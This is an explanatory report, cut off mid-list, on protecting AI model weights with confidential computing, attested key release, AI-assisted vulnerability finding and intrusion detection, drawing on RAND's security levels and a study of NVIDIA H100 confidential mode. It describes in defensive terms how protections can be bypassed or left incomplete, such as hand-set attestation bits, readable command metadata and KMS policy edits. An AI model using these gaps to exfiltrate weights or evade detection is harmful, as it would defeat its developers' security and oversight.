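# Protecting AI development infrastructure with confidential computing, model-augmented security and automated detection

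## What must be protected, from whom, and what each tool does

The weights of a large AI model are the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. They are stored in files, and anyone who has those files and the matching code can run the model. Protecting AI development infrastructure means keeping the weights, and the machines and secrets around them, safe from theft and tampering, even when an attacker, a dishonest employee or a cloud operator controls some of those machines.

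Ordinary security, such as passwords, firewalls and guarded buildings, provides much of this protection, and three further tools add to it. Confidential computing uses hardware to keep data unreadable to the rest of the machine while a chip computes on it. Model-augmented security uses AI models to find and repair flaws in software and configurations. Automated detection uses software that monitors logs, traffic and behaviour for signs of intrusion or theft, then raises an alarm or responds to the threat.

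### The assets

The usual case for protecting the weights first comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the policy research institute RAND. Developing a model takes expensive computing power, data and research, and the weights contain the result of all three. At the time, training had reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids those costs and needs only knowledge of the model's architecture, which might be inferred from the weights themselves, and the money to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Newer models have long since overtaken these, but training a model still costs far more than running a stolen one. An owner also cannot take back a leaked model, and RAND counted at least one leading model, and arguably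 two, that had already leaked irreversibly.

Checkpoints are copies of the weights and the training state, saved during training. Developers need many of them to recover from hardware failures. According to *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft by Guo and Tomlinson (2026) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), hardware in the largest AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, and a single failed node can halt a run of several weeks. A checkpoint from late in training is a nearly finished model stored on a disk. RAND catalogued 38 routes to the weights, including through extra, less secure copies, and one of its most urgent recommendations was to gather all copies onto a few monitored systems.

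Training code and the research ideas in it are harder to guard. Better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so a stolen idea can be very valuable, and a thief can reuse it in successive models. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a sequel to the RAND report, that such ideas are found in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and that some can be explained in a short conversation. Code files can be protected like any other file, but none of the three tools does much to stop an engineer from revealing an idea in conversation.

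Secrecy matters less for training data, because developers scrape much of it from public sources or buy it, but someone who can alter the data can damage the model that learns from it. Encryption keys are the smallest asset, sometimes only 32 bytes long, but an encrypted file of several terabytes stays secret only if its key does.

### Where the weights are readable

Encryption turns data into ciphertext that is useless without the key. Data may need encryption in three states: at rest on a disk, in transit over a network, and in use in a computer's memory and processors while a program works on it. Encryption at rest and in transit is routine. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body within the Linux Foundation, called protecting data in use "the new frontier" in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2023).

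In practice, a model's weights have to be decrypted before it can run. To produce an answer, a chip repeatedly multiplies the user's input, converted to numbers, by the weights, and multiplying by ordinary ciphertext gives meaningless results. Homomorphic encryption allows computation directly on ciphertext, but it is far too slow for models of this size. Weights also have to be online to be useful, on machines that strangers can send requests to, while some other valuable secrets can be kept entirely offline. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) gives the examples of the master keys behind website certificates and the "cold wallets" that hold cryptocurrency.

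During training, the weights are held in high-bandwidth memory packaged with the accelerators, the chips built for AI computation, such as GPUs. This memory also holds the training data in use and the gradients, the corrections that training applies to the weights. All of this data is normally readable. A large run uses thousands of accelerators, which constantly exchange gradients and updated parameters over fast links, and this traffic is also readable unless the hardware encrypts it. The system periodically writes a checkpoint to storage, where encryption at rest can protect it. On a conventional server, however, the data first passes through the host, the ordinary processor and operating system that run the machine, and the host can read it.

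More copies of the weights are made after training. RAND considered five settings in which weights need protection: training, research on the finished model, the developer's internal use, a public service, and installation on another organisation's premises. In each setting, the weights move from encrypted storage through the host into accelerator memory. A public service keeps them there continuously because the chip must reread them for practically every token it produces. Conventional encryption therefore protects the weights on disk and over the network, but leaves them exposed in accelerator memory while they are in use.

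### The data centre and its weak points

Guo and Tomlinson's draft, published in July 2026 as NIST SP 800-239 and open for comment until late September, gives a map of the building's computers. It has four zones. The computing zone contains the servers full of accelerators, the links between them and the software for training and running models. The storage zone holds datasets, checkpoints and finished weights, on everything from local disks to huge object stores. The access zone is the connection to the outside: users and administrators log in there, a gateway passes customers' requests to the models, and transfer machines move data in and out. From the management zone, administrators configure the rest, and it is also where the monitoring and the security team's alarms come together. (Power, cooling, walls and staff vetting are outside the draft's scope.)

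For someone guarding weights, four of the threats that Guo and Tomlinson describe matter most.

Insiders already have access. An administrator or contractor may steal data, sabotage it or expose it by mistake. Guo and Tomlinson also count AI agents as insiders because the agents act autonomously inside the system.

Firmware is the low-level software that starts and controls hardware. Most servers have a baseboard management controller, a small separate processor that lets administrators remotely restart the machine, change its boot settings and install firmware without involving the operating system. Attackers who take over this controller, or the code that boots the server, can bypass the operating system's protections and keep their access after the owner reinstalls the operating system or replaces the disks.

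On shared hardware, a malicious customer of a cloud provider may break out of a virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares a physical one) and reach the host or another customer's memory. Even without breaking out, a customer may find remnants of the previous job in an accelerator's memory if the system fails to clear it. Trust is also a problem, because the model's owner, the users and the data centre operator each need protection from the other two.

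Flaws can enter through the supply chain. In December 2022, attackers inserted a malicious component called torchtriton into the software dependencies of PyTorch, one of the main frameworks for training models. Hardware can also arrive with a backdoor, though planting one takes far more effort.

These threats are hard to defend against because many of them give the attacker control of the layer that is supposed to enforce the rules. File permissions, for example, don't stop someone who controls the operating system that checks them.

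### How strong an attacker

Calling a system "secure" means little without saying which attackers it is secure against. Most of the field now uses the scale from RAND's 2024 report. The report sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind them. It also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the class with the same number.

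| Level | Attack it should stop | People and time | Budget | Some of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 | Access controls, logs, multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic attacks | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, keys in a key management system |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million | Automated anomaly detection, narrow software interfaces to the weights |
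| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million | Confidential computing, hardware limits on output rate |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years | Up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network for weights outside production use |

RAND put insiders and crime syndicates together in the third row because defending against either costs about the same. The fit is poor, since insiders have much less money and skill than a syndicate but start with real access. The levels are cumulative, and redundancy increases from two independent layers of security at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

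The scale is less exact than it looks. RAND derived it from the literature and from interviews with 32 experts, and no one has tested whether a system that meets the SL4 list would survive a ten-million-dollar operation. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The definitions are also worded more weakly at the top. A system at SL4 "can likely thwart" its class of attacker, while a system at SL5 only has to be one that "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. A company's report that it has reached some level is therefore best read as a statement about its practices, and only indirectly about what an attacker would achieve.

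In 2024, RAND judged SL5 impossible to reach. In March 2026, the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators, published a first draft of Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues' *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. The standard is meant to make SL5 attainable by 2028 or 2029, and it includes a physical cap on how fast data can leave the enclosures that hold the weights.

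The table names two of the three tools, detection at SL3 and confidential computing at SL4. It does not name model-augmented security, but it includes the work that tool does, which in 2024 required hiring people with rare skills. RAND's SL4 calls for a security team that can discover previously unknown vulnerabilities itself, and SL5 calls for a proactive search for them.

### What each tool does

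Confidential computing relies on the trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, a part of a computer whose memory and execution the hardware shields from everything else on the machine. Code outside a TEE cannot read or tamper with the data inside it, as Microsoft explains in *What is confidential computing?*. This restriction applies even to the operating system and the cloud provider's own software.

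Attestation lets the owner of model weights check that a TEE is genuine and see which code it is running. When a program loads into the TEE, the hardware computes a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash of the code, and signs a report containing it with a secret built into the chip. The report goes to a key management service (KMS), which holds encryption keys and controls their use. If the measurement matches a version the owner has approved, the KMS releases the key to the weights, which are decrypted inside the TEE. If someone has altered the program, the measurement differs and the weights stay encrypted. An attacker who has taken over the host's operating system then gets at most ciphertext, whereas on an ordinary server they could copy the weights out of memory.

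The approved program may still have a bug. A server that answers customers processes text from strangers, and a flaw in how it handles that text could let one of them run commands inside the TEE, where the weights are readable. Attestation would not detect this, because the code is still the code the owner approved. Model-augmented security can reduce this risk by finding and fixing such flaws before anyone uses them. Serious flaws are common. RAND counted almost 30,000 reported vulnerabilities with a critical severity score in the decade before 2024, and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library that many experts have examined, had 21 of high severity in nine years. Attackers can also use AI models to search for flaws, so defenders need to find them first.

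Some thefts exploit no flaw. An employee may copy data that their job allows them to access, or a criminal may log in with that employee's stolen password. Detection is meant to catch these thefts, as well as those that exploit bugs the search has missed. Theft of weights is easier to detect than theft of a key or a research idea, because terabytes are hard to move without leaving a trace in network traffic, while a key or an idea could fit in a single message. Protecting keys therefore depends almost entirely on never releasing them from the KMS except to an attested TEE.

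### OpenAI's 2024 proposal

The idea of using these tools together goes back at least to a post OpenAI published on 3 May 2024. It proposed six measures: trusted computing for AI accelerators, network and tenant isolation, new physical and operational security methods for data centres, AI-specific audits, AI for cyber defence, and continuing research with redundancy built in.

The measure for accelerators is confidential computing, extended from ordinary processors to GPUs. OpenAI hoped it would let a GPU prove that it was genuine and unmodified. It also hoped to keep weights encrypted until they reached the GPU, so that an attacker who broke into the host or the storage system could not read them, and to let owners encrypt weights for particular GPUs, so that a stolen file would not open on anyone else's. Under AI for cyber defence, the post described early forms of the other two tools.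 Language models would speed up the work of security engineers and sift security logs too voluminous for human analysts. OpenAI reported that it was already using them to sift logs. The measures on the list were meant to work together as defence in depth, which assumes that each control will fail at some point and arranges them so that the whole still holds.

The proposal contained no design, no measurements and no account of how the controls would connect. OpenAI presented it as a call for investment and research. At the time, OpenAI's own research clusters relied on more conventional protections. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* lists key management services for credentials. For unreleased weights, it lists approval by several people, restrictions on outgoing traffic and detection controls that OpenAI did not disclose.

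OpenAI wrote that success was "far from given" for the weakest part, confidential computing for GPUs. The technology was only just coming onto the market, and the versions for ordinary processors had already had vulnerabilities. RAND made it one of its urgent priorities that same year, citing a strong consensus in industry, but judged that it was not yet ready for production as of mid-2024.

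## How confidential computing shields weights on processors and accelerators

A TEE on a server's CPU covers the processor and the part of memory that it encrypts. Accelerators are separate devices, so the weights have to leave the CPU's TEE and cross a connection that the host controls. NVIDIA was the first company to sell a GPU with protections for this, the Hopper-generation H100.

### From power-on to a running model

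Every start-up check depends on a hardware root of trust, a part of the chip that nobody can change after manufacture. The CPU's root of trust comes from Intel or AMD, and the GPU's consists of boot code in read-only memory and a private key that NVIDIA fuses into each chip. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, software, firmware and the host never have access to this key.

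From there, each stage of the start-up checks the next. Secure boot blocks any firmware without a valid signature from the manufacturer. Measured boot records a hash of each piece that loads, so someone can later check which version is running. A system needs both, because an old version with a known vulnerability may still carry a valid signature.

The host completes its own secure boot and then starts the hypervisor, the software that creates virtual machines. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, NVIDIA's white paper on the system (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), advises the operator to attest all the hardware at this point. This is useful to the operator, but the owner of the weights can't rely on it because the host itself may be hostile.

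Next, the hypervisor creates a confidential virtual machine, using Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. The CPU gives this machine its own encryption key, which lasts only as long as the machine does. A circuit in the CPU encrypts whatever the machine writes to its private memory and decrypts it when the machine reads it back. The hypervisor can still switch the machine off, but it can't read the data in that memory. The CPU also measures the software that the machine starts with and signs the result. The machine contains an operating system, the NVIDIA driver that operates the GPU, and the program that will run the model.

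The GPU must also be in confidential mode. An administrator turns this on with a setting in the GPU's permanent memory, which takes effect at the next reset. The GPU then sets aside most of its memory as a protected region. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), an independent study of the H100 by Gu, Valdez and colleagues, describes a firewall that blocks the host from this region and from most of the registers that control the GPU. Once one of the GPU's compute engines has used protected memory, it can't access memory outside the region, and bulk data leaves only through engines that encrypt it first. Confidential mode also disables the debugging port and the performance counters, which could reveal what the chip is doing, and limits the baseboard management controller to basic health readings.

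A small security processor on the GPU boots first and then checks the firmware of the GPU System Processor, which manages the rest of the chip. That firmware comes with the driver, which passes it to the GPU through memory that the host can read and alter. Altering the firmware should not help an attacker, because the security processor would reject the signature.

The driver and the GPU now need a private channel across PCIe, the standard connection between a CPU and its add-on devices. They use a Diffie-Hellman key exchange to compute the same secret without sending it, so an eavesdropper can't work it out. On an H100, they derive 44 keys from that secret for different engines, purposes and data directions.

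To send weights to the GPU, the driver encrypts them inside the confidential virtual machine and puts the ciphertext in a "bounce buffer", which is memory that the host can also read. The GPU copies the ciphertext and decrypts it inside its protected region. The cipher, AES-GCM with 256-bit keys, attaches a tag computed from the message and the key. If someone changes the ciphertext, the tag no longer matches and decryption fails. Both ends also count the messages and use the count in the encryption, so a recorded message is useless if an attacker sends it again.

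Encryption is of little use if the device receiving the data is not a genuine GPU, so the GPU's identity must also be verified. Verification software in the confidential virtual machine requests a chain of five certificates, leading from the GPU's attestation key up to NVIDIA's root certificate. It replaces the root certificate it receives with its own copy, in case someone has tampered with the driver, and checks with an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked. It then fetches the attestation report, which has room for 64 measurements of firmware and configuration, and compares the measurements with reference values that NVIDIA publishes for each version of its driver and firmware.

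A remote owner of weights needs to verify both the GPU and the virtual machine it is attached to, because an attacker could attach a genuine GPU to an ordinary virtual machine and read the weights there. Joint attestation combines the GPU's report with the CPU's signed measurement of the virtual machine. NVIDIA runs a remote service that checks the two together. A key service releases the key to the weights only after such a check, as NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* describes. The weights are then readable inside the virtual machine, cross the link to the GPU as ciphertext, and become readable again there. When the job ends, the GPU deletes the session keys and wipes its memory before anyone else can use it.

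Users can skip GPU attestation without noticing. The driver accepts no work until someone sets a "ready" bit, which NVIDIA's software does after a successful check. But NVIDIA (2025) explains in the release notes for its 580 series drivers that users can also set the bit by hand, and that a GPU in developer mode, which leaves the performance counters on, starts with the bit already set. The model runs normally whether or not the GPU has been attested, so anyone judging a deployment should ask to see the attestation results.

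### What each design requires the owner to trust

NVIDIA's is one of several possible arrangements. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes three ways to include an accelerator when serving a finished model. They differ mainly in how much the owner of the weights has to trust.

The simplest design has a single TEE, inside the accelerator. The weights stay encrypted from storage to the chip, and the key is available only on the chip. Either the accelerator generates the key itself, or a key management service releases it after checking the accelerator's attestation. Programs on the host handle only ciphertext, so they don't need a TEE. The owner has to trust the accelerator's maker, the chip and its firmware, the code that handles the weights on it, and whoever controls the key service, but not the CPU,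 its operating system or the hypervisor.

NVIDIA's GPUs can run in confidential mode only with a confidential virtual machine on the CPU, so the H100 is an example of two linked TEEs. The program on the CPU needs readable weights to encrypt them again for the GPU. Users must therefore also trust the CPU's maker and everything inside the virtual machine: the operating system, the driver and the serving software. The virtual machine has full power to configure the GPU, so an attacker who takes it over has effectively taken over the GPU. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen works that found flaws in SEV-SNP or TDX, and each such flaw could also compromise the GPU's protection.

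Attestation also relies heavily on NVIDIA. The company makes the chip, fuses the key into it, signs the firmware, publishes the reference values and runs the service that reports revoked certificates. An owner can run the verification software in their own virtual machine, but the reference values it checks against still come from NVIDIA. The owner does gain independence from the cloud operator, the party many owners worry about.

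An accelerator with no confidential mode can still be bridged to a TEE on the CPU. One approach uses CPU or hypervisor features to give the TEE exclusive access to the accelerator, for example by letting only certain processor cores communicate with it. Another treats the whole virtual machine as the TEE, with the accelerator attached. This is simpler but leaves more software that an attacker could exploit.

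Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the bridged design "not airtight" because data crosses from the CPU to the accelerator unencrypted. The owner must trust that nobody is listening on the link, that the accelerator's internals keep other users out, and that its debugging features are off, which the accelerator provides no signed report to confirm. If the hypervisor enforces the access rules, the owner must trust it too, even though much of the reason for using confidential computing was to avoid trusting the operator's software. The design is best seen as a way to limit access on hardware that has no stronger protection.

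### Which hardware protects what

All three designs treat the accelerator as a single device, but large models rarely fit on one. A model with 400 billion weights, at one byte each, needs 400 GB of memory for the weights alone, and the H100s that Gu and colleagues tested have 80 GB apiece. Protection therefore also depends on the links between accelerators.

The table compares the main kinds of hardware. "Not stated" marks a lack of evidence, and the protection may or may not exist.

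| Hardware | TEE on the CPU | Accelerator memory | Links between accelerators | Whole rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Hopper (H100, H200) | Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP | Host access blocked, contents unencrypted | Unencrypted | No, at most 8 GPUs |
| NVIDIA Blackwell (B200, B300) | Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP | Host access blocked, contents probably unencrypted | Encrypted | No, at most 8 GPUs |
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 | NVIDIA's own Vera CPU | Described as protected, encryption not stated | Encrypted | Yes, 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs |
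| AWS Trainium | AWS Nitro | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Google TPU | Google Confidential Space | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| AMD accelerators | AMD SEV-SNP | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Hopper GPUs support two kinds of confidential computing. With one GPU per virtual machine, all the weights and user data that cross the PCIe link should be encrypted. For larger models, a mode called Protected PCIe assigns eight GPUs and the four switches between them to one virtual machine. It encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but not traffic over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. Gu and colleagues report that NVIDIA left this traffic unencrypted for speed. An attacker who could tap those links or switches might read or alter what the GPUs send each other. According to NVIDIA's announcement of this mode, attestation covers the switches as well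 as the GPUs. However, attestation only shows that the devices are genuine and correctly configured.

Blackwell closes this gap by encrypting NVLink traffic in hardware. According to a reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, the encrypted link runs at close to the speed of an unencrypted one. Nertney and Mandakolathur described encrypted eight-GPU systems in August 2025, but NVIDIA's release notes from the same month still allowed only one Blackwell GPU per virtual machine. By June 2026 the feature was working. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran large models on eight B200s with NVLink encryption on, and well-configured systems lost only a few per cent of their speed when serving a model. For buyers, the installed driver and firmware therefore matter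 as much as the chip model.

Eight GPUs are enough to serve many models, but not for a large training run. Clusters connect servers using GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card move data directly in and out of GPU memory, but the 2025 release notes list it as incompatible with confidential mode on both generations. Without it, data bound for another server must first pass through the confidential virtual machine.

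Vera Rubin, which NVIDIA launched in January 2026, extends the security boundary to a whole rack. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a single security domain covering 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the connections between them, and StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* adds that every bus is encrypted. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that the platform has since gone into production. The rack's CPUs are NVIDIA's own Vera chips, which have confidential computing built in, so an owner would depend on one company for both the CPU and GPU TEEs, whereas Hopper and Blackwell systems involve two. These descriptions come from NVIDIA and press coverage of its products, so they are better evidence of what the company intends the rack to do than of how well it does it.

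Sources disagree about whether Blackwell encrypts its high-bandwidth memory. Asad and Grunseid write that weights stay encrypted even "in GPU memory". Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) write in *CloakLM*, a paper on hiding the layout of weights in memory, that Hopper and Blackwell control who can read the memory but store the weights there as plaintext. They say encrypting every access would slow the chip down too much.

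NVIDIA's documents support Jain and colleagues but don't settle the matter. According to the release notes, the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell product, encrypts traffic to its external memory chips. The B200 entry includes no such statement. This difference would make sense if NVIDIA considers the B200's memory hard enough to reach already because it is inside the same package as the processor. The only contrary evidence in these documents is a loose phrase in the white paper about keys for "the virtual machine and GPU memories". Asad and Grunseid's own list of what the system encrypts includes the PCIe link, the command channel and NVLink, but not memory. They also state that they measured performance and did not audit security.

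A deployer should therefore assume that weights in a B200's memory are stored as plaintext and protected only by access controls. These controls are enough to stop a hostile hypervisor, as long as the firmware has no flaws, but they would not stop someone who could open the package and probe the memory directly. NVIDIA excludes that attack from its threat model.

Less information is available about the other vendors. A paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic lists AWS's Nitro System and Google's Confidential Space among the major clouds' confidential computing products, but for isolating programs on the CPU. Nitro goes further than most in that AWS designed it to give its own staff no access to customers' machines. A third party has reviewed that claim, though the paper notes that such controls are hard for outsiders to verify. The paper's only example of an accelerator with built-in confidential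 computing is the H100.

AMD's SEV-SNP is one of the two main CPU technologies, and NVIDIA's GPUs can use it. VentureBeat presents Helios, AMD's rack of its own accelerators, as an alternative to Vera Rubin with links based on open standards, but reports only its speed and memory size, not what it encrypts. A developer who plans to use Trainium, TPUs or AMD accelerators should ask the vendor the table's questions. Until the vendor answers, it is safest to assume the bridged design, in which the CPU's TEE is sound and everything beyond it is exposed.

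### What an independent study found inside NVIDIA's system

NVIDIA has published the source code of some drivers and attestation tools for the H100's confidential mode, but most of the mode is proprietary, including the firmware, the CUDA software that programs use to run work on the GPU, and the detailed specifications. In a study first released in July 2025, Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University tried to infer how the mode works. They added monitoring code to the open drivers and substituted a modified encryption library to see when the closed software used it, then compared what they saw with NVIDIA's patents. Their test machine had AMD processors with SEV-SNP, and they gave one H100 to each virtual machine because their system did not support more.

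Much of the account above comes from their reconstruction, including the order in which the GPU's processors start, the 44 keys and the certificate chain. They also tested the firewall by reading all of the roughly 4.2 million locations through which a host can reach the GPU's registers. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of these returned a value other than zero and 80.25% returned an error. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, which is good evidence that the firewall works. But 1,042 locations still returned other values, and because NVIDIA has not published what most of its registers do, nobody outside the company can say whether all of those are harmless.

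The study then followed data across the PCIe link and found six separate paths, each with its own form of protection.

| Path | What it carries | What a hostile host can learn or change |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU System Processor | The driver's requests and the replies | Can read the labels on messages, and perhaps reorder, repeat or drop them |
| Memory transfers through that processor | Small blocks of data | Can tell large transfers from small ones by timing |
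| Memory faults | Reports of failed memory accesses | Can see when a new fault occurs |
| Unified virtual memory | Pages moving between CPU and GPU memory | Can read and alter the queue of the channel that sets up the others |
| Memory scrubbing | Orders to erase freed memory | Can read the orders and tamper with the signal that they are done |
| CUDA | Weights, user data and the programs that use them | Unknown |

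The command path is the most serious of the confirmed cases. The driver encrypts each command's content but leaves the surrounding metadata readable in shared memory, including the pointers that show which message comes next. An attacker who controls the host can watch this metadata to follow the driver's activity and sometimes guess the type of command. The attacker might also be able to change the pointers so that the GPU skips a command or runs it twice, which Gu and colleagues call a partial loss of integrity.

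The path that sets up unified virtual memory has a similar weakness. An attacker could tamper with its queue to point the GPU at their own commands, but the commands need a valid signature, so the GPU should refuse forged ones. Commands to scrub memory are also signed, but the reply is not. In principle, a forged reply could lead the driver to treat memory as erased when it is not. The engine responsible can decrypt but not encrypt, and the study found no explanation for that choice.

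The timing leak is minor by comparison. Gu and colleagues recorded 4,394 transfers over the life of one virtual machine. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less, but size made little difference among the smaller transfers. An observer would learn roughly how much data moved but nothing about its content.

None of these weaknesses exposes the weights, but the study could not check the CUDA path, which the weights travel over. Gu and colleagues saw the CUDA software fetch the right kinds of keys and call the encryption library, and they inferred the rest from what a secure design would need. Asad and Grunseid later counted 17,505 calls to the decryption function on a B200, covering 8.44 GiB, while 8.25 GiB of data moved from the GPU to the CPU. If large amounts of data had been travelling unencrypted, the decrypted total should have been smaller than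 the amount moved. Bulk copies therefore seem to get the protection NVIDIA describes, at least from GPU to CPU. The smaller items on the path, such as the settings that launch each program, remain unverified.

The researchers also could not observe the hand-over between two of the GPU's processors during start-up, because it happens inside the chip. An NVIDIA talk and NVIDIA's patents differ on which processor produces the attestation report. Gu and colleagues think this difference doesn't affect security, since both processors are within the trusted boundary. The driver code suggests that NVIDIA rearranged these roles again for Blackwell, so the H100 findings may not all apply to it.

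The researchers reported all their findings to NVIDIA before publishing. They recommend encrypting the bookkeeping data as well as the content, evening out the timing, and documenting the registers that stay open. They say the leaks arose because NVIDIA built the system by adding protection to older software one path at a time, which makes it easy to miss something.

A newer method could remove much of that risk. Under two standards, TDISP and IDE, the CPU and GPU encrypt the PCIe link in hardware, and the GPU accesses the confidential virtual machine's memory directly. The driver would no longer have to decide which items to encrypt, and the bounce buffers would no longer be needed. Blackwell GPUs have the hardware for this, but the CPU, the firmware and any switch in between must support it too. Linux gained its first support for link encryption in version 6.19, in February 2026, and Asad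 and Grunseid's system was still using bounce buffers that June.

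## Releasing the weights only to approved code

A thief can rent a genuine H100 in confidential mode, and the hardware will shield the thief's program as well as it shields the owner's. A TEE therefore protects the weights only if the key that decrypts them never reaches a program the owner hasn't approved. Attested key release enforces this by having a key management service (KMS) check which code a TEE is running before releasing the key.

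### Two keys and a signed report

The owner encrypts the weights with a data key, usually 32 random bytes. The KMS then encrypts, or "wraps", the data key with a second key that never leaves the KMS. The wrapped key is useless without the second key, so the owner can keep it in ordinary storage beside the encrypted weights. With this method, called envelope encryption, the KMS processes only a few bytes, however large the model is.

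Releasing the weights only to approved code also means that a thief needs permission under the key management service (KMS) policy to read them, rather than knowledge of a secret, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out. This is because a well-built KMS never reveals its own key. It only performs operations with that key, such as unwrapping a data key, for callers that its policy allows.

*Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, a post by Confidential AI, which sells software for this purpose, describes a typical case. A developer wants to license an expensive model to a customer who will run it on their own infrastructure, but a customer who can read the weights could copy them and stop paying. We can call the developer Larch and the customer Brannock, a hospital group that rents servers from Corvid, a cloud provider. Larch runs the KMS itself.

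1. Larch encrypts the weights with a data key, wraps that key in its KMS, and sends Brannock the encrypted weights and the wrapped key.
2. Larch adds the measurement of its serving program to the KMS policy, along with the CPU and GPU configurations it accepts.
3. Brannock starts the program in a confidential virtual machine on one of Corvid's servers. The program asks the KMS for a challenge, a random number that works only once.
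4. The program generates a fresh public key and a matching private key, which stays inside the virtual machine. It then obtains an attestation report that puts its measurement, the challenge and the public key under the hardware's signature.
5. The program sends the report and the wrapped data key to the KMS.
6. The KMS checks the signature and the manufacturer's certificates, confirms that it issued the challenge, and looks for the measurement in its policy.
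7. If everything matches, the KMS unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the public key from the report, and sends it back.
8. The program recovers the data key with its private key and decrypts the weights inside the virtual machine.

Most of these steps come from Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design. Corvid's network carries every message, so a dishonest Corvid administrator can record them all, but can't decrypt the KMS's reply without the private key. If the administrator substitutes their own public key, the hardware's signature no longer matches, and if they resend an old report, it contains the wrong challenge. An engineer at Brannock who alters the program to save the weights to disk gets no key either, because the measurement changes.

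This protection depends on what the measurement covers. An attestation usually describes the software present when a virtual machine starts. Many operators use Kubernetes, a system that starts programs in packages called containers on whichever machine has room. These containers arrive after the hardware has taken its measurement, so it doesn't cover them. Confidential AI found that different workloads on the same machine had identical attestations, so any of them could have fetched another's keys. Kubernetes' own controller couldn't be trusted to tell the workloads apart, because it ran outside the TEE and might be under an attacker's control. The company had to give each workload an identity and tie that identity to the signed attestation report. Its system also withholds the key from an approved program if someone starts it with different arguments.

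Anyone judging a deployment should check exactly what the measurement includes, because anything left out can change unnoticed. The policy must also require joint attestation, so that the KMS checks the GPU as well as the CPU.

### Who could still decrypt the weights

Anyone who can edit the KMS policy can decrypt the weights. They can approve a program that exports the weights, or exempt their own account from attestation, and the KMS will then release the key as designed. In an example from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, an owner keeps the encrypted weights and the KMS in one AWS account, and an attacker who takes over the administrator's login needs only "a simple policy edit" to gain access. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists a compromised key-release administrator among the threats that confidential computing does not cover.

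An owner should therefore count anyone who can edit the policy, or grant someone else that right, as having access to the weights. At SL3, RAND limits the ability to copy weights to 20 people and requires at least two people to approve changes to sensitive code. SL4 adds a delay of at least 24 hours to changes in the code that handles the weights, so that colleagues have time to notice and block a malicious one. RAND wrote the approval and delay rules for code, but they should also apply to a KMS policy, because changing one line can expose the whole model.

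The location of the KMS determines who else could get in.

| Where the KMS runs | Who could still decrypt the weights | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's service | The provider, anyone who can edit the policy, and anyone who takes over the owner's cloud account | The owner must trust the company that the TEE was supposed to exclude |
| The model owner's own machine | The owner's administrators and anyone who takes over the machine | The owner must build a secure KMS and check attestations correctly |
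| Inside the TEE | Someone who breaks the TEE or exploits a flaw in the approved code | Some TEEs have nowhere to keep a key when they restart |

The cloud provider's own service is the most convenient choice, and some of these services can already check attestation reports. It may be good enough for an owner who mainly fears outside hackers. But it undermines the promise that the provider can't read the weights, because the provider controls both the machines that hold the key and the software that enforces the policy.

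Moving the KMS to the owner's machine prevents an attacker from editing its policy through the cloud account. But the new machine has administrators too, and an attacker who takes it over can edit the policy there. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's claim that the move "eliminates the risk of policy edits by a threat actor" therefore seems too strong. The owner also takes on difficult engineering. For example, if the KMS checks signatures incorrectly, an attacker could replace the enclave with a malicious one and still pass the check.

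A KMS inside the TEE generates the key there and never exports it, so administrators cannot grant themselves the key unless the code has a function for doing so. Some enclaves based on virtual machines lose the key when they restart, because they have no permanent storage and no private source of randomness that would produce the same key again. One workaround is to keep an enclave running permanently with the key in its encrypted memory, but the key is lost if that enclave fails and no other has a copy.

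Confidential AI's design is in between. Its key broker runs in its own confidential virtual machine, so the machine's operator can't read the keys from memory, but the model provider still sets the policy.

Wherever the KMS runs, it protects only encrypted copies of the weights. Training outside a TEE leaves an unencrypted original, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend destroying as soon as the encrypted version is ready. Otherwise, a thief could steal the original and would not need a key from the KMS.

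### What RAND asks for at SL4 and SL5

For SL4, RAND sets three conditions on the TEE that protects the weights:

- It must resist physical attacks.
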